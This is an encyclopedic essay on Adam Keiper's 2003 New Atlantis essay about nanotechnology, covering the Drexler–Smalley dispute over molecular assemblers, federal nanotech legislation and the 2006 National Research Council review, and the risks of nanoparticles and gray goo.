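# Adam Keiper's "The Nanotechnology Revolution" and The New Atlantis on the risks of nanotechnology

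## What Keiper's 2003 essay argues

Adam Keiper's *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) is an essay on the science and politics of nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. It appeared in the second issue of The New Atlantis, a Washington quarterly on science, technology and society, where he was managing editor. He mainly argues that scientists were using the word "nanotechnology" for two fields. One was a branch of materials science with products already on sale. The other was the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build almost anything by placing molecules where a designer wants them. Nobody had done this, but Keiper thought it could "utterly remake or even destroy" the world.

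### The journal and its editor

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research and advocacy group, launched The New Atlantis in May 2003. In its announcement, *The New Atlantis Journal Launches* (2003), founding editor Eric Cohen complained that policymakers knew too little about science and that scientists thought too little about the consequences of their research. In his opening editorial in The New Atlantis (2003), Cohen promised to help readers avoid "the extremes of euphoria and despair". He also argued that writers on new technology should avoid speculation that has lost touch with science, but still describe what science might make possible in terms that citizens and statesmen can judge. *Welcome to The New Atlantis*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, praised the plan to discuss such questions but found Cohen more sceptical of technology than he needed to be.

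The New Atlantis's editors vet what it prints, without peer review. Its current statement of purpose, *Our Purpose*, describes it as a nonpartisan "public journal of ideas", though conservatives founded it and its writing on embryo research and human enhancement has mostly taken their side. The journal left the Ethics and Public Policy Center at the start of 2018. Its present editor, Ari Schulman, wrote in The New Atlantis (2023) that "a consistent suspicion of utopianism" had kept it steady for twenty years, and added that anti-utopians can fall for utopia too.

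Keiper was one of the founders of The New Atlantis and, according to the journal, edited it from 2007 to 2017. He then ran the books and arts pages of The Weekly Standard until it closed. Tikvah's profile *Adam Keiper* lists his later post as executive editor of The Bulwark and his 2016 testimony to Congress on automation and jobs. He has a degree in political science and came to nanotechnology as a political writer who had read the technical literature. He ends the essay by asking others to do roughly the same.

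### The two meanings of nanotechnology

Keiper begins with the standard history of the field. In a lecture in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman proposed working on matter at scales down to single atoms, and saw nothing in the principles of physics to prevent it. The lecture drew little attention. About fifteen years later, Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science suggested the word "nanotechnology" for work precise to about one nanometre, a billionth of a metre. The scanning tunnelling microscope, invented in 1981, let researchers see single atoms clearly, and they then found that it could also pick atoms up and put them down. In 1989 a team at IBM used it to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. Meanwhile, chemists discovered new forms of carbon, including the nanotube, which is about 100 times stronger than steel at a sixth of the weight.

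Most of what was called nanotechnology in 2003 had little to do with moving atoms one at a time. Some materials gain useful new properties when ground into nanoscale particles, and hundreds of companies were making such particles and looking for uses. Keiper calls this mainstream nanotechnology and regards most of it as materials science under a new name. He doubts that it is new, noting that Renaissance painters got some of their iridescent glazes from nanoparticles and that a National Science Foundation official had told Congress that photography counted as nanotechnology. The products he lists are modest, such as sunscreens, stain-resistant clothes, anti-fogging glass and tennis equipment. He says cosmetics companies were only "starting" to use nanoparticles, which was out of date. Nanobot's *Don't hate me because I'm nano-beautiful* (2003), a blog post from that July, pointed out that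 L'Oréal had put nanomaterials in its products since 1995.

Drexler's idea arose separately, while he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1970s. He reasoned that living cells contain molecular machinery that builds to instructions, and that engineers might adapt it to build nonliving things. He published the idea in a journal article in 1981 and presented it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler now calls his proposal molecular manufacturing. It centres on the assembler, an imagined machine of molecular size that could "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement".

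A single assembler would be far too small to make anything a person could use, and a product of ordinary size would need many millions of them. So in Drexler's early account, assemblers copy themselves. If each one makes one copy, the number doubles with every generation, and forty doublings turn one assembler into about a trillion. Keiper retells Drexler's example of a rocket engine that grows in a vat. The operators pump in assemblers and a "seed" that stores the plans, then add fuel and raw materials. In less than a day, with almost no human attention, the assemblers produce a light, strong, seamless engine, without the welds and bolts of a conventionally made one.

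Keiper uses cosmetics to show how far apart the two fields are. Mainstream nanotechnology makes eyeshadow and lotion work better and last longer. With molecular manufacturing, tiny machines could adjust the colour of skin and hair, smooth wrinkles, remove fat and perhaps remould the face. Keiper quotes one writer who worries about parks full of pop-idol look-alikes. Drexler disliked the shared name as well. That June, he told Wired News that the term "nanotechnology" had become almost meaningless if it covered research on waterproof coatings.

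Keiper sides with Drexler on whether assemblers could work. He thinks that *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook full of equations and machine designs that grew out of a class Drexler taught at Stanford, did much to put the proposal on a sound technical footing, and that the chemist Richard Smalley's objections have been answered. He also says that nobody knew how to build an assembler. The rest of the essay depends on these two judgements. If molecular manufacturing were impossible, the questions Keiper raises later about bodies, weapons and human nature would mostly be moot, leaving questions of product safety and industrial subsidy.

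### Nanomedicine and its following

Some of Drexler's readers took up his vision with what Keiper calls "religious fervor". The Economist wrote of a "gospel of nanotechnology" as early as 1989, and Ed Regis, in a 1995 book on nanotechnology, described lecture audiences who felt they were among the elect. Keiper explains this mood through Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology who argued that modern people transfer their sense of the sacred to technique. Molecular manufacturing suits this well because it has invisible powers and something like a Second Coming in the "assembler breakthrough", Drexler's name for the moment when someone makes the first working assembler. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology will revive them, serves as its afterlife.

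The enthusiasts who interest Keiper most belong to what the political scientist Charles T. Rubin had called, in the journal's first issue, the "extinctionist project". This hostile label covers transhumanists and others who want to remake or replace human nature. Their hopes rested on nanomedicine, the use of tiny machines to repair the body from inside. Keiper discusses Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex who was writing a four-volume technical work on the subject.

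Freitas's simplest design is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell that would deliver oxygen hundreds of times more efficiently than a natural one. It could treat lung and heart disease or replace blood in a transfusion. The same device could also enhance healthy people, letting a diver hold his breath for hours or a soldier fight harder. Drexler had gone further, arguing that ageing is a physical disorder like any other, which machines that repair cells might halt or reverse. Keiper notes Drexler's own concession that such machines might mend damaged brain tissue but could not restore lost memories.

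The religious comparison may explain why people believed in molecular manufacturing, but it has no bearing on whether they were right. Keiper treats the followers as a kind of church but the proposal itself as sound. That combination was uncommon in 2003, when most critics who mocked the followers also dismissed the technology.

### The forecasts

Keiper collects predictions of when all this would happen and finds them scattered. Freitas told one interviewer that his kind of nanomedicine was "at least 10 to 20 years away" and gave another a figure of 40 years. Britain's defence ministry expected nanotechnology to hit its stride no sooner than 20 or 30 years on, while a Canadian expert thought it would begin to change daily life dramatically in 10 to 20. Several of the dates have now passed:

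| Forecast in Keiper's essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| A worldwide nanotechnology market above $1 trillion by 2015 (US government) | Depends on the count. Whole products with any nanoscale part in them, computer chips included, can add up to such a sum; nanomaterials alone come nowhere near it |
| Those who control nanotechnology will rule the world economy by 2015 (a group opposed to it) | Wrong |
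| Nanotechnology in manufacturing by 2019 (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) | True of nanoscale materials, and already true in 2003; false of machines like Drexler's |
| An all-purpose nanotech entertainment system around 2020 (an unnamed writer) | Wrong |

Two of the forecasts have some claim to success, but only if "nanotechnology" means the mainstream kind. This is good evidence for Keiper's thesis about the word, though he did not apply it here. He set the government's market projection, which was about materials and electronics, beside Freitas's estimate for robots in the bloodstream, as if both predicted the same event.

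### The politics of the National Nanotechnology Initiative

The federal government was funding the mainstream field. It spent $116 million on nanotechnology in 1997 and about twice that in 1999. In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to coordinate six agencies' work, and Congress approved it with an initial budget of $422 million. A Clinton official later told Scientific American that it takes "new, exciting, cutting-edge" things to get more money out of the budget process. President Bush asked for another $100 million in his first year and brought in more agencies. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, put the federal allocation at $774 million for 2003, with $849 million projected for 2004. In 2005 The New Atlantis expected spending to pass $1 billion.

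Keiper found that the politics around this money had not yet taken shape. The industry had a lobby, the NanoBusiness Alliance, with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich as honorary chairman. The best-organised opponent was the ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organisation. Keiper expected groups on the left to form a coalition against nanotechnology, modelled on the campaigns against genetically modified food, and expected libertarians, patient groups and most of the political establishment to oppose it.

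Molecular manufacturing had almost no advocates in Washington. Its main organisation, the Foresight Institute, was in California. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986 to prepare society for advanced technologies, especially nanotechnology. (The institute still runs prizes and workshops on molecular machines, and now also works on artificial intelligence, neurotechnology and longevity.) Foresight had drafted safety guidelines, but no company had adopted them. The NNI was so focused on mainstream work that Drexler's version had found, Keiper wrote, "neither a great advocate nor a great critic". In a later article, The New Atlantis claimed that Washington was funding nanotechnology because its leaders believed in Drexler's version. If so, confusion over the word brought considerable funding to mainstream work such as making better coatings.

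### What Keiper recommended

Congress was considering a bill that would set "grand challenges" for nanotechnology, long-term goals like President Kennedy's goal of putting a man on the Moon. Keiper's boldest recommendation was that one of them should be to build the first assembler. The programme could have smaller goals on the way, such as a basic nanoscale computer or a nanoscale robotic arm, just as the Mercury and Gemini flights came before Apollo.

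This is surprising a few pages after his account of what assemblers might do in the wrong hands, which runs from weapons that kill chosen groups of people to new instruments of torture. Keiper does not explain why a government should hurry to develop such a machine, though his essay offers a basis for an answer. He thinks that a worldwide renunciation of the research, which the technologist Bill Joy had called for, would be exceedingly hard to enforce, since small laboratories can do the work and pass it off as ordinary chemistry. A reader who accepts that may conclude that an open public programme should build the first assembler. But Keiper never makes this argument, and anyone making it would need to show that the programme would not simply make the danger arrive sooner.

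Keiper was less enthusiastic about a plan to involve the public, which Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had proposed that April at a House Committee on Science hearing (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Winner wanted Congress to assemble small panels of ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome, chosen much as courts choose juries. The panels would read documents, hear experts and opposing arguments, deliberate, and write reports with policy advice. Keiper called this "an excellent gesture" but doubted that a few panels writing obscure reports would inform the public. He thought education was needed most among reporters, who would then ask the right questions, and politicians in the Capitol, who could lead.

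The objection applies to only part of Winner's case. He did offer the panels as one way to inform debate, but his main concern was who gets to speak early. He told the committee that promoters of a technology usually define it first and loudest, and that the public gets its say only after the important choices have been made. Nuclear power and genetically modified food had both lost public support in this way. Better newspapers would not have changed who took part in those early choices. Winner's suggestion also had some success, since the nanotechnology act that Congress passed later in 2003 names citizens' panels among the means of gathering public input.

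Keiper ends with four kinds of disruption to expect if molecular manufacturing is ever developed, though he says that anyone can "at best, only speculate" about them.

- People will complain that the benefits are not reaching the poor. Keiper expects this problem to fade quickly, as he thinks it usually does in a market economy, and offers the "digital divide" of the 1990s as one that was "all but gone".
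- Whole industries will reorganise and jobs will disappear. Abundance may make people hedonistic, or less materialistic, or leave them without a purpose. He suspects that these worries may prove as groundless as earlier ones about what people would do with their leisure in an age of computers.
- Society will have to answer the "extinctionist" challenge and decide how far to alter the human body, and whether to choose a future "as men or machines".
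- People will have to rethink their place in the universe. Precise control over matter might deepen their appreciation of life, or destroy their respect for an imperfect world and for themselves.

The treatment of inequality is the weakest of these. Roughly four in ten American adults still did not use the internet in 2003, so the divide was far from gone. Winner had also told the committee in his written statement that predictions of a new technology equalising wealth have usually proved false. Keiper gives the subject a few lines because he is more interested in the last two items, which are the journal's own concerns.

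Keiper expects public debate to stay "much lower to the ground", focused on where to invest and on measurable health risks. He ends with advice for people who care about what nanotechnology means for human nature, that is, the journal's own readers and writers. He says they must master the scientific and political details, offer more than "lamentations", and say how nanotechnology might do some practical good.

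### Reception

The essay has drawn few published responses. The Kurzweil Library's *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, a notice posted on Ray Kurzweil's website in September 2003, summarised it in a few sentences without comment. The philosopher George Khushf made the most substantial use of it in a volume of workshop papers from the National Academy of Engineering, where he cites Keiper for the point that any ethics of nanotechnology has to begin by settling what the word means.

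Khushf then distinguishes three meanings of nanotechnology where Keiper had two. They are Drexler's, a "grab bag" that includes anything between 1 and 100 nanometres, and the NNI's, which covers structures that have new properties because of their size. He prefers the NNI's because an ethics of the grab bag would only be the ethics of many unrelated projects, and Drexler's programme was marginal, with only one company, Zyvex, stating assemblers as its goal. The extra category exposes a gap in Keiper's scheme, which leaves out technologies between better eyeshadow and a whole new face, such as cheap molecular computers that erode privacy and devices that connect nerves to electronics. Neither needs an assembler, and Khushf thinks some of the hard ethical questions will come from such technologies.

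## Whether molecular manufacturing is possible: Drexler, Smalley and the federal study

Keiper believed that assemblers could work, a claim that had already been disputed for several years. The leading sceptic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new class of carbon molecules. In June 1999 Smalley testified to a House subcommittee at the same hearing as Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle, according to Foresight Institute's *Historical Interest*. In written testimony that Keiper quotes, Smalley called Drexler's version of nanotechnology "just a dream" and said that "simple facts of nature" would keep it from becoming real.

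Smalley was a leading campaigner for federal nanotechnology research, and he feared that talk of runaway machines would reduce public support for the field. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* excerpts a report backing the NNI in which he dismissed such machines as "an impossible, childish fantasy".

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley gave his reasons in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. His answer to how soon we would see Drexler's robots was "never." He asked readers to picture an assembler that adds up to a billion atoms a second to whatever it is building. Even at that speed, one machine would need about 19 million years to place the atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Whether an atom bonds where the machine puts it depends on the exact positions of all the other atoms nearby. Smalley concluded that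 the machine would have to control all of those atoms at once, with an arm for each.

Smalley saw two problems with this. The first, "fat fingers", is that the reaction takes place in a region about one nanometre across, and the arms cannot all fit because they are themselves made of atoms. The second, "sticky fingers", is that an atom bonded to the hand carrying it will often not come off in the right place. Both phrases already appear in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Finney (2001), who copied long extracts from Smalley's article to a mailing list, found little in it that was new to people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

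The Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* quickly announced rebuttals from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. In 2003 Drexler wrote an open letter accusing Smalley of attacking a straw man. He said he had never proposed handling single atoms with fingers. His assemblers would position reactive molecules, and he noted that enzymes and ribosomes (the molecular machines that build proteins in cells) work without fingers.

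Keiper declined to go into the technical details, but he called the essence of Drexler's response "devastating." Drexler had argued that if atomically precise structures are fundamentally unfeasible, then so is life. Keiper added that no one had yet made a "rock-solid argument" that molecular manufacturing was impossible.

### The exchange of December 2003

The best-known part of the dispute came a few months after Keiper's essay, in Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters: an open letter from Drexler, a reply from Smalley, a second letter from Drexler and a final one from Smalley.

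Smalley began his reply by apologizing, and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He was pleased that Drexler also thought the fingers impossible. But he argued that moving whole molecules would be even harder, since the machine would have to control several atoms in each one. He agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme instead, but asked where the enzymes would come from, how the assembler would pick the right one, and how it would detect and replace damaged ones.

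Smalley's main objection was that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so cannot build anything that is chemically unstable in it. Living things make many materials, he wrote, but not steel, copper, titanium or crystals of silicon. A water-based assembler could therefore never build a laser or a computer memory. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

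In his second letter, Drexler answered by describing a desktop factory in which computers control the work, conveyors carry the parts, and positioning devices of various sizes join small parts into larger ones. The factory makes products of ordinary size, including more factories, and uses no enzymes, living cells or "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots." This differs from the vat of self-copying assemblers in *Engines of Creation*, which Keiper had described again that summer and Smalley was still attacking. Drexler had worked out the factory in *Nanosystems* in 1992, and returned to it in a 2004 paper on gray goo.

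The smallest devices in the factory would do mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a machine brings the reacting molecules together. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, and a chemist relies on some sites being more reactive than others. A machine could press a molecule against one chosen site and keep it away from the others, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. It could also hold the molecule and the site in the best position while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected about a million steps a second, which allows roughly a million collisions for each step.

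The magazine illustrated one such reaction, which adds carbon to a surface. A tool carries a small, highly reactive piece of carbon along a path with no energy barrier and inserts it into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds still holding the carbon to it, and pulls away to break the other. On the question of materials, Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes without living cells. This answers half of Smalley's question well, since Smalley's own laboratory made nanotubes from hot gas, without water. But such methods make material in bulk, and Drexler still had to show that a machine could do similar chemistry at one chosen site after another.

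Smalley's last letter contains the best scientific argument for his side. He wrote that you cannot get precise chemistry by pushing two molecules together, just as you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. A reaction has to follow a particular path through a space whose dimensions are the coordinates of the atoms. Twenty atoms have sixty coordinates, three each, but an arm that holds a molecule rigidly sets only six, three for the molecule's position and three for its angle. The forces between the atoms determine the rest. Smalley accepted that a robot arm would produce a reaction, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want".

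Drexler had partly answered this in advance. He had argued that atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them. If one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer can choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

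The central question is which reactions mechanosynthesis can perform, and it is a much better question than Smalley's objection about fingers. If there are enough reactions of different kinds, a designer can combine them into a general-purpose factory. Otherwise, mechanosynthesis will be a specialised technique. Chemists can find out only by testing candidate reactions one at a time, by calculation and then by experiment, so neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle the question in a letter.

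Smalley closed by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school pupils near Houston and read 30 of the essays they had written beforehand. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. Their fear may have been real, but it doesn't affect whether such nanobots are chemically possible.

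### What living cells prove

The appeal to life works well against Smalley's 2001 article, which called the finger problems fundamental and unavoidable for any machine that builds with atomic precision. The ribosome is such a machine, and it follows genetic instructions to make proteins with every atom in place, without running into those problems. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle extend the argument in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They find it unclear why other classes of precise molecules could not be built by positioning the parts, since ribosomes already build one class that way.

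The question is fair, but it does not establish that others exist. A ribosome joins amino acids into a chain, using the same kind of bond each time, and the chain then folds largely through its interactions with the surrounding water. Drexler's machines would have to form many kinds of bonds in three dimensions, in stiff materials, without the help of a liquid. Cells prove that molecular machines can follow instructions and copy themselves despite constant thermal jostling, but they are weak evidence that dry, general-purpose machines can do the same.

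Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov at MIT had shown that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with almost no water. So there are many possibilities between biology as we know it and Drexler's dry factory.

Keiper was therefore right that Drexler had refuted the finger argument, but this proved less than Keiper thought. Keiper put the whole burden of proof on the critics, who had to show a fatal flaw. Smalley put it all on Drexler, and even treated his failure to provide a "working strategy" as a tacit admission that the idea could not work. It makes more sense to expect Smalley and Drexler each to prove his own claim. Smalley did not prove that such factories could never work, and Drexler's evidence that they would work was a set of calculations about machines that nobody could build.

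No one has proved molecular manufacturing impossible. That is a good enough reason to study it, but not to make the first assembler a national goal, as Keiper wanted. The Moon programme, by contrast, began with rockets that already flew. Drexler himself called for an independent scientific review as the "first step", and for a while Congress seemed likely to order one.

### The study that Congress changed

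In April 2003 Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute described the benefits of molecular manufacturing to the House Science Committee. The following month the committee reported a bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, with a section that called for the National Academy of Sciences to review the subject within three years. The review was to identify the main barriers to molecular manufacturing and seek a consensus on whether it was feasible. If it was, the reviewers were to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

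According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Senate's own bill provided for two research centres where the House wanted studies. Congress passed a version of the Senate bill in November, and President Bush signed it on 3 December, two days after the Drexler–Smalley exchange appeared. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) did order a feasibility study, but of "molecular self-assembly" rather than molecular manufacturing.

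The two phrases sound alike but mean very different things. In self-assembly, molecules moving at random settle into an ordered structure because it has lower energy, as water does when it freezes, without a machine placing them. Chemists had been doing this for years, and nobody doubted that it was feasible. *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003) collects reactions to the change, including one from the newsletter editor Paul Holister, who compared the new study to one on the feasibility of sharpening a stick with a sharp knife. Oddly, Congress used the same Act to request a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, but not a study of whether anyone could make them.

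The industry's lobby, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had a part in this. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, told the journalist Howard Lovy that the Alliance had gone to the staff of Senator John McCain, whose committee handled the bill, complained about the House's "troublesome section", and urged the government to focus on technologies likely to reach the market within about 15 years. The Alliance's newsletter then celebrated that the final bill, "contrary to earlier drafts", had no elaborate study of Drexler's proposal. The Alliance's head, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. But Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* also quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

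Most of these accounts reached the public through people who wanted the study. Still, Tinker was describing his own organisation's lobbying, and the newsletter supports his account. It is less clear who chose the new wording, or when. Nanobot (2003), Lovy's blog, reported on 13 November that a federal official had described a 30 October draft that already contained "molecular self-assembly". The Alliance certainly asked for the change and got it, but nobody has shown that its request decided the matter.

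### What Congress thought it was paying for

*The Nanotech Schism*, which The New Atlantis published in its Winter 2004 issue and lists without an author, argued that the change had gutted the study. It called Modzelewski's attacks on Drexler's supporters "unkind, unfair, and untrue", and said that Modzelewski and Smalley should welcome a chance to disprove ideas they considered fantasies. It also said that Drexler and Smalley had failed to address each other's arguments, and that Smalley had finally replaced scientific reasoning with an emotional appeal. The first point is fair, but the second overlooks Smalley's argument about reaction paths, which he made in the same letter as his remark about the children.

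In the same article, The New Atlantis called Washington's belief in Drexler's version the "real reason" for the spending. Some evidence supports this. Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the country was moving from miniaturisation to "an age of self-replication", and the White House website described building things atom by atom. The Act also lists artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that the programme should consider, which suggests that Congress had more than better coatings in mind.

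But much of this language fits either kind of nanotechnology. Even Smalley hoped to build "one atom at a time", in the same report where he called nanobots a childish fantasy. The journal's other witness, Representative Mike Honda, said only that the research would be long-term and "sometimes high-risk", which could describe any basic research. The House had asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, which suggests its members saw this as an open question. Many legislators probably had a vague hope of something revolutionary, which helped to sell the bill, and a firmer interest in jobs and international competition. The journal listed these economic motives first when it returned to the subject a year later.

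The New Atlantis published a short editorial, *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, in spring 2005. By then the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, had begun its review of the federal nanotechnology programme, and in February its committee had held a workshop with critics and supporters of molecular manufacturing. The editors praised the committee for taking the subject seriously. They hoped for a clear analysis of molecular manufacturing's technical potential and a clear recommendation on whether to fund it.

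### The 2006 review

They got about half of this. The National Research Council committee published its report, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. Its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* quickly answered the question Congress had asked, finding that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices and that manufacturers were already using it. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision, so the change of wording did less damage than The New Atlantis had feared.

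The committee explained that self-assembly alone will not make such products because it cannot correct mistakes. If each of *n* joins goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a million, a product with a million joins is perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million joins only about once in 22,000 tries. Cells and factories deal with this problem by removing bad parts and restricting how parts can move, and Drexler's factory would need such methods too.

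The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it reported no fatal flaw. But it had trouble judging them because experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the arguments did "not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky's work led to spaceflight, while the space elevator studies have so far led to nothing, so the comparison fairly reflects the committee's uncertainty.

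The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory and to the long-term goal. Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as encouragement, though the encouragement was modest. The committee gave no support to Smalley's "never" and little to Keiper's Apollo-style programme, since it could not say which research path such a programme should follow. The New Atlantis had hoped in 2004 that a study would settle the matter "once and for all", but there were too few experiments to review for any study to do that.

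### The state of the technology

Researchers have now done some of the experiments, a few of them before the review. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2003 a group in Osaka used only mechanical force to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back.

The most advanced work with a practical use is in silicon. Researchers cover a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen and remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a microscope tip, which leaves gaps where phosphorus can enter. Australian scientists used this method in the early 2000s to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company in Sydney, reported a processor with eleven quantum bits based on phosphorus atoms placed this way. This is manufacturing with nearly atomic precision,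 but it is not mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense, because the tip only determines the site and random motion in a gas brings the phosphorus to it.

CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has recently come closer to the chemistry Drexler proposed. Its researchers attach specially designed molecules to a silicon surface, then bring a microscope probe close enough for one of the molecules to pull a hydrogen atom off its tip. They can do this reliably, and they expect the method to work with other elements.

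Chemists have also made progress in liquids, where Drexler proposed to start in his second letter. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread and joins three amino acids in the order it reaches them, although this takes many hours. Drexler suggested protein design as the first step towards molecular machines in 1981, and biochemists can now design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes.

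Nobody has built an assembler or any other machine that makes a complex solid object through a long series of mechanically guided reactions. The list of reactions known to work this way is still about as short as Smalley expected, though no one has shown that it must stay short. Speed is also an obstacle, because a microscope typically takes seconds or longer for each operation, while each of the smallest devices in Drexler's factory would need to perform about a million a second.

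## How dangerous it would be: nanoparticles, gray goo and deliberate weapons

Keiper called the health and environmental threats of mainstream nanotechnology "far less frightening" than the hypothetical dangers of Drexler's version, even though nanoparticles were already on sale in 2003 and Drexler's assemblers did not exist. Among those hypothetical dangers, he feared people who would design machines to do harm more than he feared an accident. He was ranking the dangers by how bad they could be, and nanoparticles would have come first if he had ranked them by how likely they were to hurt somebody in the next ten years.

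### Nanoparticles

Grinding round particles down to a hundredth of their diameter gives the same mass of material a hundred times as much surface to react with living tissue. Very small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. A substance that is harmless as an ordinary powder may therefore be harmful as nanoparticles, and tests on the powder cannot establish whether the nanoparticles are safe.

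Keiper reports that a Rice University centre directed by Vicki Colvin surveyed the scientific literature on nanoparticles, a field with more than 12,000 citations a year, and found no documented research on their risks. In April 2003 Colvin told Congress that society had paid an "enormous price" for failing to evaluate asbestos and the pesticide DDT before industries grew up around them, and she called for immediate testing. In July the NanoBusiness Alliance said it would also study the risks.

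The survey's result was a little too bleak, because toxicologists had shown in the early 1990s that very fine titanium dioxide inflamed rats' lungs more than the same mass of larger particles did, but they called the particles "ultrafine" rather than "nano". Colvin's comparison with asbestos has held up for at least one material. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, though tangled ones did not. The European Union now requires safety data on nanoscale forms of chemicals and requires nanomaterials in cosmetics to be labeled, while the United States regulates nanomaterials mainly under its general laws on chemicals, food and drugs.

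In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis in 2007, Keiper called safety "low-hanging fruit". Environmentalists and consumer groups feared the particles, and businesses feared that unfounded alarm would turn the public against their products, so they could all support more research.

### Gray goo and the arithmetic of doubling

Gray goo is the scenario in which self-copying machines escape, feed on living things and turn them into more machines. Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation*, in a passage Keiper quotes at length. The machines need not be gray or gooey. Drexler used the name to mean that something able to wipe out all life might still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start it, and concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

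The numbers that make the scenario frightening come from an earlier chapter of *Engines of Creation*, which is about manufacturing. Drexler imagines a machine made of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If only the original machine did any copying, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy makes copies too, so the number of machines after *t* seconds is

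N = 2^(*t*/1,000)

Ten hours allows 36 doublings of 1,000 seconds each, and 2³⁶ is 68,719,476,736, so Drexler's "over 68 billion" is correct. If the machines are mostly carbon, they would still weigh only a milligram or two in total at that point. They would pass a tonne after about 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after about 38, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day" and "less than two days".

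Drexler's machines float in a bottle of chemicals, and he adds that the chemicals would run out long before the machines outweighed the Earth. The formula assumes that every machine always has fuel and the right raw materials within reach and never breaks down, conditions that would not be guaranteed for machines loose in a forest. It also ignores how the machines would travel and what would happen to their heat.

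### Freitas's analysis

Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) tried to estimate these limits ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). Some would slow the machines without stopping them. Published designs for diamond-like machines used a far higher proportion of sulphur than living things or rocks contain, and a shortage of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Machines carried by the wind from a single site would need about a month to spread around the world, however fast they copied themselves. But an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to about six hours.

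Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that the machines would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they make, a figure he takes from Drexler. He puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so processing all of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its surface temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, a surface 4°C warmer radiates roughly an extra 10¹⁶ watts. The time needed is then

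5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts ≈ 5 × 10⁷ seconds

which is about 20 months. Machines that worked faster would have to heat the planet more.

Keiper wrote that self-copying machines could in theory destroy the biosphere "in under three hours", given certain unlikely conditions, but that the sudden rise in temperature they caused would alert the authorities. The figure evidently comes from Freitas, who left heat out when he estimated that the smallest plausible machine, copying itself every 100 seconds, would need about 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

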